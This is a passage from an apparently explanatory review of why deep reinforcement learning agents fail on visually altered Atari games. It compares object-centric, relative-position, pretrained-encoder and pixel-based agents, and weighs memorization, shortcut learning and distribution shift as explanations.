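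An extractor that works from the screen could fail on the same changes as the agent. A detector trained on Breakout's normal colors might miss a red paddle, so the agent would receive a picture with no paddle. A detector based on motion should be less sensitive to color, but it may miss objects that stand still, such as bricks. To measure these failures, researchers could train a detector on the original game only, freeze it, and report both its errors and the agent's score after recoloring.

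Extractors that label objects also need the right categories. The agent with object planes failed on Amidar's pigs because the categories were wrong, even though the boxes were correct. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) further examines such layered inputs as a way to reduce agents' dependence on shortcuts.

### Lists of objects and relative positions

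A symbolic agent receives a list of objects, with properties such as type and position, instead of a picture. Recoloring normally doesn't change this list, but the agent can still learn a shortcut. In the object-mask study, a symbolic agent won ordinary Pong by 19 points but lost by 19 when the opponent stood still. In Breakout, it scored about the same with a red ball and paddle (34) as in the ordinary game (33), but both scores are low.

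SCoBots, the readable decision-tree agents described earlier, had the smallest average performance drop of any agent in the HackAtari test, at 20% on the altered games. Their performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games in the human study. Unlike the agent with the plain list, they work with relations between objects.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much it matters whether positions are relative. They choose one object as an anchor, usually the player's figure, and subtract its position from every other object's:

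relative position = object's position − anchor's position

If the player is at (80, 40) and an object to collect is at (85, 40), the object's position relative to the player is (5, 0). It is still (5, 0) if they are at (120, 90) and (125, 90). An agent that uses absolute positions has to learn to move right separately for each case. The researchers also use relative velocities.

They trained agents on 13 games for 40 million frames, with five runs each. The lists went into either an ordinary network, which has fixed places for the objects, or a transformer, which can handle objects in any order. The next table gives the loss in performance on HackAtari's altered games and on a screen with the whole image shifted slightly. Each test covered ten of the 13 games.

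| Agent | Altered games | Shifted screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, absolute positions | 62% | 44% |
| Ordinary network, relative positions | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 4% | about 1% |
| Pixel-based PPO | 7% | 88% |

The shift is cosmetic, but it ruins the pixel-based agent's performance. An agent given relative positions is unaffected because adding the same amount to every position leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the agent's input stays the same, as it does with the binary masks.

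Pixel-based PPO's loss was only 7% across the altered games, even though it collapsed in Boxing and Breakout. The figure is an interquartile mean, so complete failure in a few games could have little effect on it. It also depends on which altered games are included, since many changes do little harm. The large differences between agents using absolute and relative positions are therefore more informative than the small ones between agents using relative positions and pixels.

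Relative positions also improved play in the original games. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human reference score is 1, they raised the transformer's score from 0.54 to 1.10, compared with 0.69 for pixel-based PPO. The ordinary network improved much less, from 0.62 to 0.77, and a few games, such as Asterix, account for much of the difference.

As before, the researchers supply part of the solution. OCAtari again reads the objects from the game's memory, and Derstroff and colleagues say they assume a perfect extractor. They also choose the anchor by hand. In a simple chasing game they designed, an agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode with the player as the anchor and 1.4 times with a fixed landmark. With either anchor, the input stays the same when the whole screen shifts, so the extra catches must come from choosing an object that matters for the task.

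### Pretrained encoders

A pretrained vision network might provide some of the benefits of an object extractor without reading the console's memory. In *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on a million frames of each game before training an agent to play it. One network learned to separate moving objects, others to find key points on objects, and another to produce a general description of the game's state. They then froze these networks. A small module learned how much weight to give each network's output at each moment, and a PPO agent learned to play from the weighted sum.

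The frames came from random play, which rarely removes many bricks in Breakout. The networks were therefore trained on almost no frames with a half-empty wall, and the agent scored only about 100. Adding frames from an expert's games raised the score to 346. So a frozen encoder can fail on unfamiliar frames even in the unaltered game.

Piccoli and colleagues tested Breakout agents in 25 combinations of paddle and brick colors. Agents with pretrained encoders averaged about 45 points, compared with about 13 for ordinary PPO agents. But the encoder agents scored 346 in the normal colors, and 396 after the researchers tuned the training settings, so they probably lost most of their skill when the colors changed.

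There is also reason to doubt that color caused the whole loss. The encoder agents averaged between 43 and 46 for every paddle color, including black. HackAtari recolors the ball along with the paddle, and a black ball and paddle should disappear against Breakout's black background, so scores should be much lower with black than with the other colors. Something common to all 25 tests, such as a difference in the game's settings, may have lowered the scores. Running the unaltered game with the same settings would show whether that happened.

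In Pong with the opponent standing still, the encoder agent won by 13.6 points on average. The researchers compare this with a 12.6-point loss for ordinary PPO reported in the earlier HackAtari study. The difference is large, but the two agents didn't train and play under identical conditions.

An agent that used only Swin, a large network trained on ordinary images, did much worse, losing every point in unaltered Pong and scoring 8 in unaltered Breakout. The researchers attribute this to the difference between Atari screens and Swin's training images. Swin's features might still be stable under recoloring, but that helps little if an agent can't learn to play from them.

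### World models and vision-language models

A world model learns to predict what will happen next, and an agent can use its predictions to plan or practice. Such an agent might cope better with a cosmetic change, since the game's rules stay the same, but only if the model still recognizes the situation in the new picture. There seem to be no published tests of world models on visually altered Atari games.

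World models tested on other tasks are also sensitive to visual changes. *VIGOR* (2026) reports that DreamerV3, a world-model agent, performs much worse on simulated control tasks after large changes to the background color, lighting or camera position. Additional training to make its internal representations consistent raised its average score on the altered tasks from 635 to 768, so the weakness can be at least partly fixed. In a block-pushing task, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) finds that most of the tested world models plan much less successfully even after mild visual changes. They tolerate a few distracting squares on the screen but fail quickly as more are added.

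Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, might have some of the everyday knowledge that people use when a game changes color. Delfosse and colleagues suggest connecting such models to JAXtari to test this, but they haven't reported any results. A fair test would also have to measure how well the model plays the original game, because the score of a model that already plays badly can't drop much when the colors change.

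## Why do irrelevant pixels change the action, and is this memorization?

A network computes its action from every pixel it receives, but training corrects only the parts of that computation that the training frames use. The simplest case is a linear value estimate, in which the value of an action is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses:

Q(left) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Every other action has its own set of weights. After a step of play, the learning rule moves the estimate toward its target by adjusting each weight:

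change in wᵢ = learning rate × (target − Q) × xᵢ

If the learning rate is 0.01 and the estimate is 2 too low, the weight of a pixel with brightness 0.5 rises by 0.01. The weight of a black pixel doesn't change, because xᵢ is 0. A pixel that is black in every training frame therefore keeps its initial random weight, which has no effect on the estimate during training because it is always multiplied by zero.

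The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a real agent. Suppose moving left is worth 1.0 and moving right 1.2, so the agent moves right. An experimenter then draws a shape that raises 50 background pixels from 0 to 0.4. If their untrained weights are 0.02 for left and 0 for right, the shape adds

50 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.4

to the value of left. Left is now worth 1.4 and right still 1.2, so the agent moves left, although the ball and paddle are where they were. Nothing in the sum marks the extra 0.4 as coming from an unfamiliar source, which fits the overestimated values that Witty and colleagues found in Amidar.

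In this example, all 50 weights for left have the same sign, whereas random weights usually have both signs and largely cancel. If the weights for both actions varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the shape would typically shift the difference between the two values by about 0.08. Close decisions would be the most vulnerable, since that shift would overturn a lead of 0.2 less than 1% of the time but a lead of 0.05 about a quarter of the time. A shape that stays in place also adds the same amount in every frame, so it biases the agent toward the same action each time and the errors don't average out over a game.

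Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. If the training data never vary in some directions of the input space, the weights in those directions stay at their random starting values. The network's sensitivity to changes in the unused directions is then very likely to be at least

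√(kℓ / 2md),

where k/m is the share of hidden units that are active and ℓ/d is the share of directions that the data never use. If both shares are one half, this is about 0.35, and more training doesn't reduce it. Under further conditions, one small change in an unused direction can flip the network's answer for any input of the familiar kind.

The proof doesn't cover convolutional networks, and it uses a carefully chosen harmful direction, whereas nobody chose the rectangle in Breakout to do as much damage as possible. Still, the theory suggests two remedies. Smaller starting weights make the unused weights smaller. A weight penalty shrinks them slightly at every step, and if it removes one millionth each time, less than 1% remains after five million steps. In experiments by Melamed and colleagues, smaller starting weights protected networks against changes outside the directions of the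 training data, but hardly at all against changes within them. If this carries over to Atari, weight penalties should help more against a shape in an empty area than against a recolored ball.

### What changes in a convolutional network

A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere on the screen, so it can be well trained even though the middle of the Breakout screen is usually black. The argument about untrained weights therefore doesn't apply directly to the filters.

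In the Atari network from Zhang and colleagues' video-background experiments, the last filters produce 32 maps of 7 by 7 numbers. The network flattens these into a list of 1,568 numbers and connects each one to 512 units. Each connection has its own weight, so an edge in the middle of the screen and the same edge at the top pass through different weights in this layer. The layer has about 803,000 weights, while all the filters together have about 59,000.

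Suppose one filter responds to the edges of bricks. In ordinary play, it may never respond in the middle of the screen, so the 512 weights leading out of that position keep their random initial values. When the brick-sized rectangle appears there, the filter responds and sends its signal through those random weights. This would explain why such a small shape does so much harm, but nobody seems to have checked it inside a failed agent. In a real network, some of those weights may also get trained, because each of the 49 positions covers a patch of 36 by 36 pixels that overlaps its neighbors, and a filter that responds to bricks may also respond to the ball.

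*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that this layer matters. In the larger network introduced with IMPALA, the layer holds 83.76% of the 626,256 parameters when the input is a 64 by 64 image. The researchers became interested in it after a programming mistake shrank only this layer to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still performed well. They then replaced the flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each map to its average, so the weights are no longer tied to particular positions.

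On unseen levels of Procgen, their largest network scored 17% higher than the standard design with 35% fewer parameters. The gains were largest in games where the view doesn't stay centered on the player, where position-specific weights should cause the most trouble. But new Procgen levels change the layout as well as the appearance, and Trumpp and colleagues did not test altered Atari games. Pooling also wouldn't make an agent immune to a rectangle, because the rectangle would still change the averages.

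A recolored ball causes a different problem, since its pixels pass through weights that training has adjusted. Suppose a unit subtracts 0.8 from its input and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. If a ball with a gray value of 110 produces an input of 1.10, the unit outputs 0.30. At a gray value of 76, the input falls to 0.76 and the output to 0. These numbers are invented too, but they show how dimming the ball by less than a third could remove a signal that the rest of the network needs. A much larger change can be harmless if later layers make little use of the features it affects, as may be the case for a wall of red bricks.

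### When the background is informative

So far, the background has been useless to the agent. Song and colleagues' model also covers backgrounds that change with the state of the game. In version θ of a game, the agent's observation of state s is

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f renders the part that stays the same, g_θ renders the part that varies between versions, and h combines the two into one image. The agent trains on some versions, and the generalization gap is its average reward on those minus its average reward over all versions. Because only g_θ differs between versions, a policy unaffected by g_θ has no gap.

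An ordinary Atari agent trains on a single version, which leaves many policies equally good. Suppose the correct action equals some number s in the hidden state, and that f and g both happen to show s exactly. Then the policy

action = α · f + (1 − α) · g

is perfect in training for every value of α. Now suppose a new version shows −s in the background. The action becomes (2α − 1) · s. With α = 1, the agent still plays perfectly. With α = ½, its action is 0 whatever the state, and with α = 0, it does the opposite of what it should.

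Song and colleagues calculate which of these policies training finds in a simple linear control problem. When gradient descent starts from zero and trains on m versions with unrelated backgrounds, it gives the constant features only m/(m + 1) of the weight they should have and spreads the rest over the backgrounds. That is half with one version and about 91% with ten. Starting from random weights adds another error that gradient descent can't remove, for the same reason that it can't correct the weight of a pixel that is always black.

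An agent can respond to the background either because the background was useful in training or because training never corrected the response. The rectangle in Breakout fits the second explanation, since it was absent during training and the agent couldn't have learned to rely on it. Song and colleagues note that their backgrounds have to be correlated with progress, unlike those of Gamrian and Goldberg.

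The researchers trained agents on 47 levels of the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, and an agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the training target. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average rewards on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a standard small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA's network. The standard deviation between runs was about 40. The scoreboard had evidently helped the agents in training while making them somewhat worse on new levels.

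### Memorized button presses

People who say that an agent has memorized a game may mean that it has learned a fixed series of moves or which move goes with each picture. *First return, then explore* (2020) points out that either can earn a high score in the deterministic versions of Atari games.

Machado and colleagues tested the first possibility with a program called the Brute, which stores the histories of play it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally making a random move to look for something better. They compared it with DQN after 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous input.

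| Game | Brute, no random repeats | Brute, random repeats | DQN, no random repeats | DQN, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without random repeats, the Brute beats DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. Random repeats cut the Brute's score by more than 60% in every game, while DQN never loses more than about 11%. The Brute does worse because small delays soon spoil a memorized sequence. If each of ten consecutive inputs differs from the one before, the chance that the emulator carries out all ten without delay is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

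DQN may still benefit a little from predictable games. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training such agents, reports that sticky actions usually lower the scores of DQN and Rainbow, a stronger agent built on DQN, but both still learn to play.

A memorized sequence of actions can't explain the failures on recolored games, because recoloring wouldn't affect an agent that ignored the screen. The agents that Blüml and colleagues tested had trained with random repeats and still failed when the colors changed, so they must have been using the screen.

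Some trained agents ignore what they see. Zhang and colleagues replaced the entire picture with random noise in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make simple bodies walk or swim. PPO and A2C still learned policies as good as those they learned from real pictures. The researchers suggest using this replacement as a general test of whether agents use their observations. In Atari, many agents performed much worse with video backgrounds, which suggests that they need to see the game. In the few games where performance dropped only slightly, the researchers suspect that the agents may be partly ignoring the screen.

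### Memorized pictures

Gamrian and Goldberg interpret their Breakout results as overfitting. They write that the network doesn't necessarily learn the game's concepts, that it "heavily relies on the images it receives", and that it learned the detail and noise of its training data too closely. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, claim more broadly that deep networks memorize their data because they have so many adjustable weights, and that agents tend to memorize training trajectories instead of learning general skills.

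Agents don't always fail when the picture changes a lot, as they would if they had memorized whole pictures. Turning all of Breakout's bricks red changes far more pixels than recoloring the ball and paddle, yet it barely affects several agents. Random action repeats also expose agents to many slightly different situations during training, and the agents still earn high scores in new games with the usual colors.

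The success of image translation is also limited evidence that the agent had not simply stored an action for every picture. Gamrian and Goldberg's translations were imperfect, so many of the redrawn frames can't have matched any training frame exactly, and the agent's policy must extend at least a little beyond the pictures it trained on. Success with a perfect translator would not show this, because the translator would reproduce the training pictures exactly, and an agent that had only memorized them could still play.

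A network that can memorize hasn't necessarily done so. Witty and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same networks memorized random noise but learned general patterns from real data. Larger networks also don't necessarily memorize more. Song and colleagues built a test in which agents saw only the irrelevant part of each picture, so they could succeed on many versions only by memorizing each one. The standard small network could memorize 30 versions but not 50. IMPALA's larger network could memorize 2 but not 5, and the largest network couldn't memorize even 2. This might help explain why IMPALA did somewhat better than the other agents when Breakout's ball and paddle changed color, but the test used a simple control problem that is very different from Atari.

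Gamrian and Goldberg also call the negative transfer in their retraining experiments a clear indication of overfitting. This conclusion is too strong, because a trained policy that rarely tries alternative actions would relearn slowly even if its network had memorized nothing.

It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that the network learned to recognize small patterns, such as a ball of one particular brightness next to black, without learning that a darker ball is the same object. One could call this memorization, but every filter in any trained network responds to particular patterns, so the term would not distinguish these agents from other networks.

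### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Blüml and colleagues argue that agents consistently learn shortcuts, cues that happen to predict the right action in training but aren't what the task is about. They acknowledge that a lower score on a harder game doesn't prove this, because the agent may simply adapt badly. They therefore chose changes that are supposed to make the game no harder for people. If an agent fails where people cope, they reason, it must have learned the wrong policy, because added difficulty can't explain the failure.

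A lower score after a cosmetic change doesn't by itself show that the agent relied on a shortcut, because the altered game can be unfamiliar to the agent without being harder. An agent might play the right way, by tracking the ball and moving the paddle to where the ball will land. If its filters don't respond to the ball's new color, it will still miss the ball and may score no better than an agent that had relied on a shortcut.

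To establish that an agent uses a shortcut, a researcher has to identify the cue, separate it from the thing it stands for, and show that the agent's behavior depends on the cue. The experiments with Pong's opponent and Sonic's scoreboard come close to this standard. The experiments that recolored Breakout's ball and paddle don't, because a good player should watch those objects, and nobody has identified another cue that the agents were using.

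The agent may find the ball by its brightness instead of by its shape or movement. This works well during training, where the ball's color never changes. Calling brightness a shortcut just because it stops working after a change adds little to the observation that the agent failed, since by that standard any failure would be evidence of a shortcut.

The rectangle is an even poorer fit, because an agent can't have learned to follow something that was never on the screen. At most, the rectangle could have triggered a response the agent had learned for bricks.

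### Inputs that training never covered

Another explanation is distribution shift, meaning that the test inputs differ from the training inputs. This can cause failure even if nothing went wrong during training. The agent earned its rewards in only one set of colors. Many different policies could have earned the same training score, and training did not favor the ones that also work when the ball is red.

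Bertoin and Rachelson give an example of this from image recognition. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from one dataset, MNIST, and tested them on another, USPS.

| Training method | Accuracy on MNIST training digits | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | 81.6% |
| Dropout | 99.7% | 77.7% |
| Batch normalization | 100% | 65.6% |
| Local feature swapping | 99.9% | 91.2% |

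The training scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the large differences on the new digits. The researchers' own method, local feature swapping, randomly swaps neighboring positions in the last filters' output maps during training, so later layers can't depend on a feature being in one exact place. They report that it also improves generalization in Procgen. But swapping positions teaches a network to tolerate small displacements, not new shades, so it seems less likely to help with a recolored ball.

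Distribution shift is also consistent with the Amidar results, where the agent did worst on boards whose internal representations were least like those from training. It is consistent with the rectangle's effect as well, because training may never have corrected the weights that first come into use when the rectangle appears.

Red bricks are as new to the agent as a red ball, so novelty alone can't explain why one is harmless and the other makes it fail. To explain the difference, we need to know how much each change affects the values or probabilities of the actions. In principle, one could calculate this from the network's weights by following the altered pixels through each layer. Nobody seems to have done so for the agents that failed in HackAtari, and without that calculation, we can't use novelty to predict which change will make which agent fail.

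People can play with a red boxer without having practiced with one, but they have seen familiar things in different colors and lighting all their lives, and that experience taught them to ignore many such changes. Their example shows that a learner can have this ability, but not that an agent could get it from a single game in a single set of colors.

Distribution shift and shortcuts can occur together, as they do in Song and colleagues' calculation. Some of the weight on the background comes from its usefulness in training, and some is left over from random initialization. For cosmetic changes to Atari games, distribution shift is usually the safer explanation because it doesn't assume a hidden cue that nobody has found. Where researchers have found such a cue, as in Pong, the shortcut explains more.

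### Does the agent have a concept of a ball?

Before most of these experiments, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed the Breakout agent famous for tunneling through the wall in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He argued that the agent had no real understanding of a wall or a tunnel and had only learned what to do in particular situations. As evidence, he cited the altered Breakout layouts of Kansky and colleagues, on which A3C did badly.

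Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) made a related argument about Frostbite in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. A DQN had trained on the equivalent of about 924 hours of play, while the human player had practiced for about two. They also pointed out that a person who knows the game can immediately play it with a different goal, such as getting the lowest score or coming as close as possible to 100 points without going over, whereas the network would need to be retrained. They attribute this flexibility to people's models of objects, causes and other agents.

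Marcus was probably right about tunnels, since the agent that Tosch and colleagues later tested didn't aim for gaps. It is less clear whether he was right about the ball. If having a concept of a ball includes recognizing one in a new color, most of the agents in the HackAtari test lack it. But the translation experiment suggests that the frozen Breakout agent kept much of its skill at responding to the ball's position once the picture looked familiar. The fault must therefore lie largely in perception, the step that turns the picture into features the rest of the network uses.

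That conclusion applies most directly to the added shapes that Gamrian and Goldberg tested, because nobody seems to have tried translation on HackAtari's recolored games. To locate the fault more precisely, researchers could train a small readout to predict the ball's position from the output of the agent's filters, using only ordinary frames, and then test it on frames with a red ball. If the readout were still accurate, the problem would lie in the layers after the filters. If it failed, the new color would probably have disrupted the features the filters produce.

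Recoloring can't test the kind of understanding that Lake and colleagues meant. It barely affects an agent that receives binary masks, but that agent would still need new training to aim for a low score.
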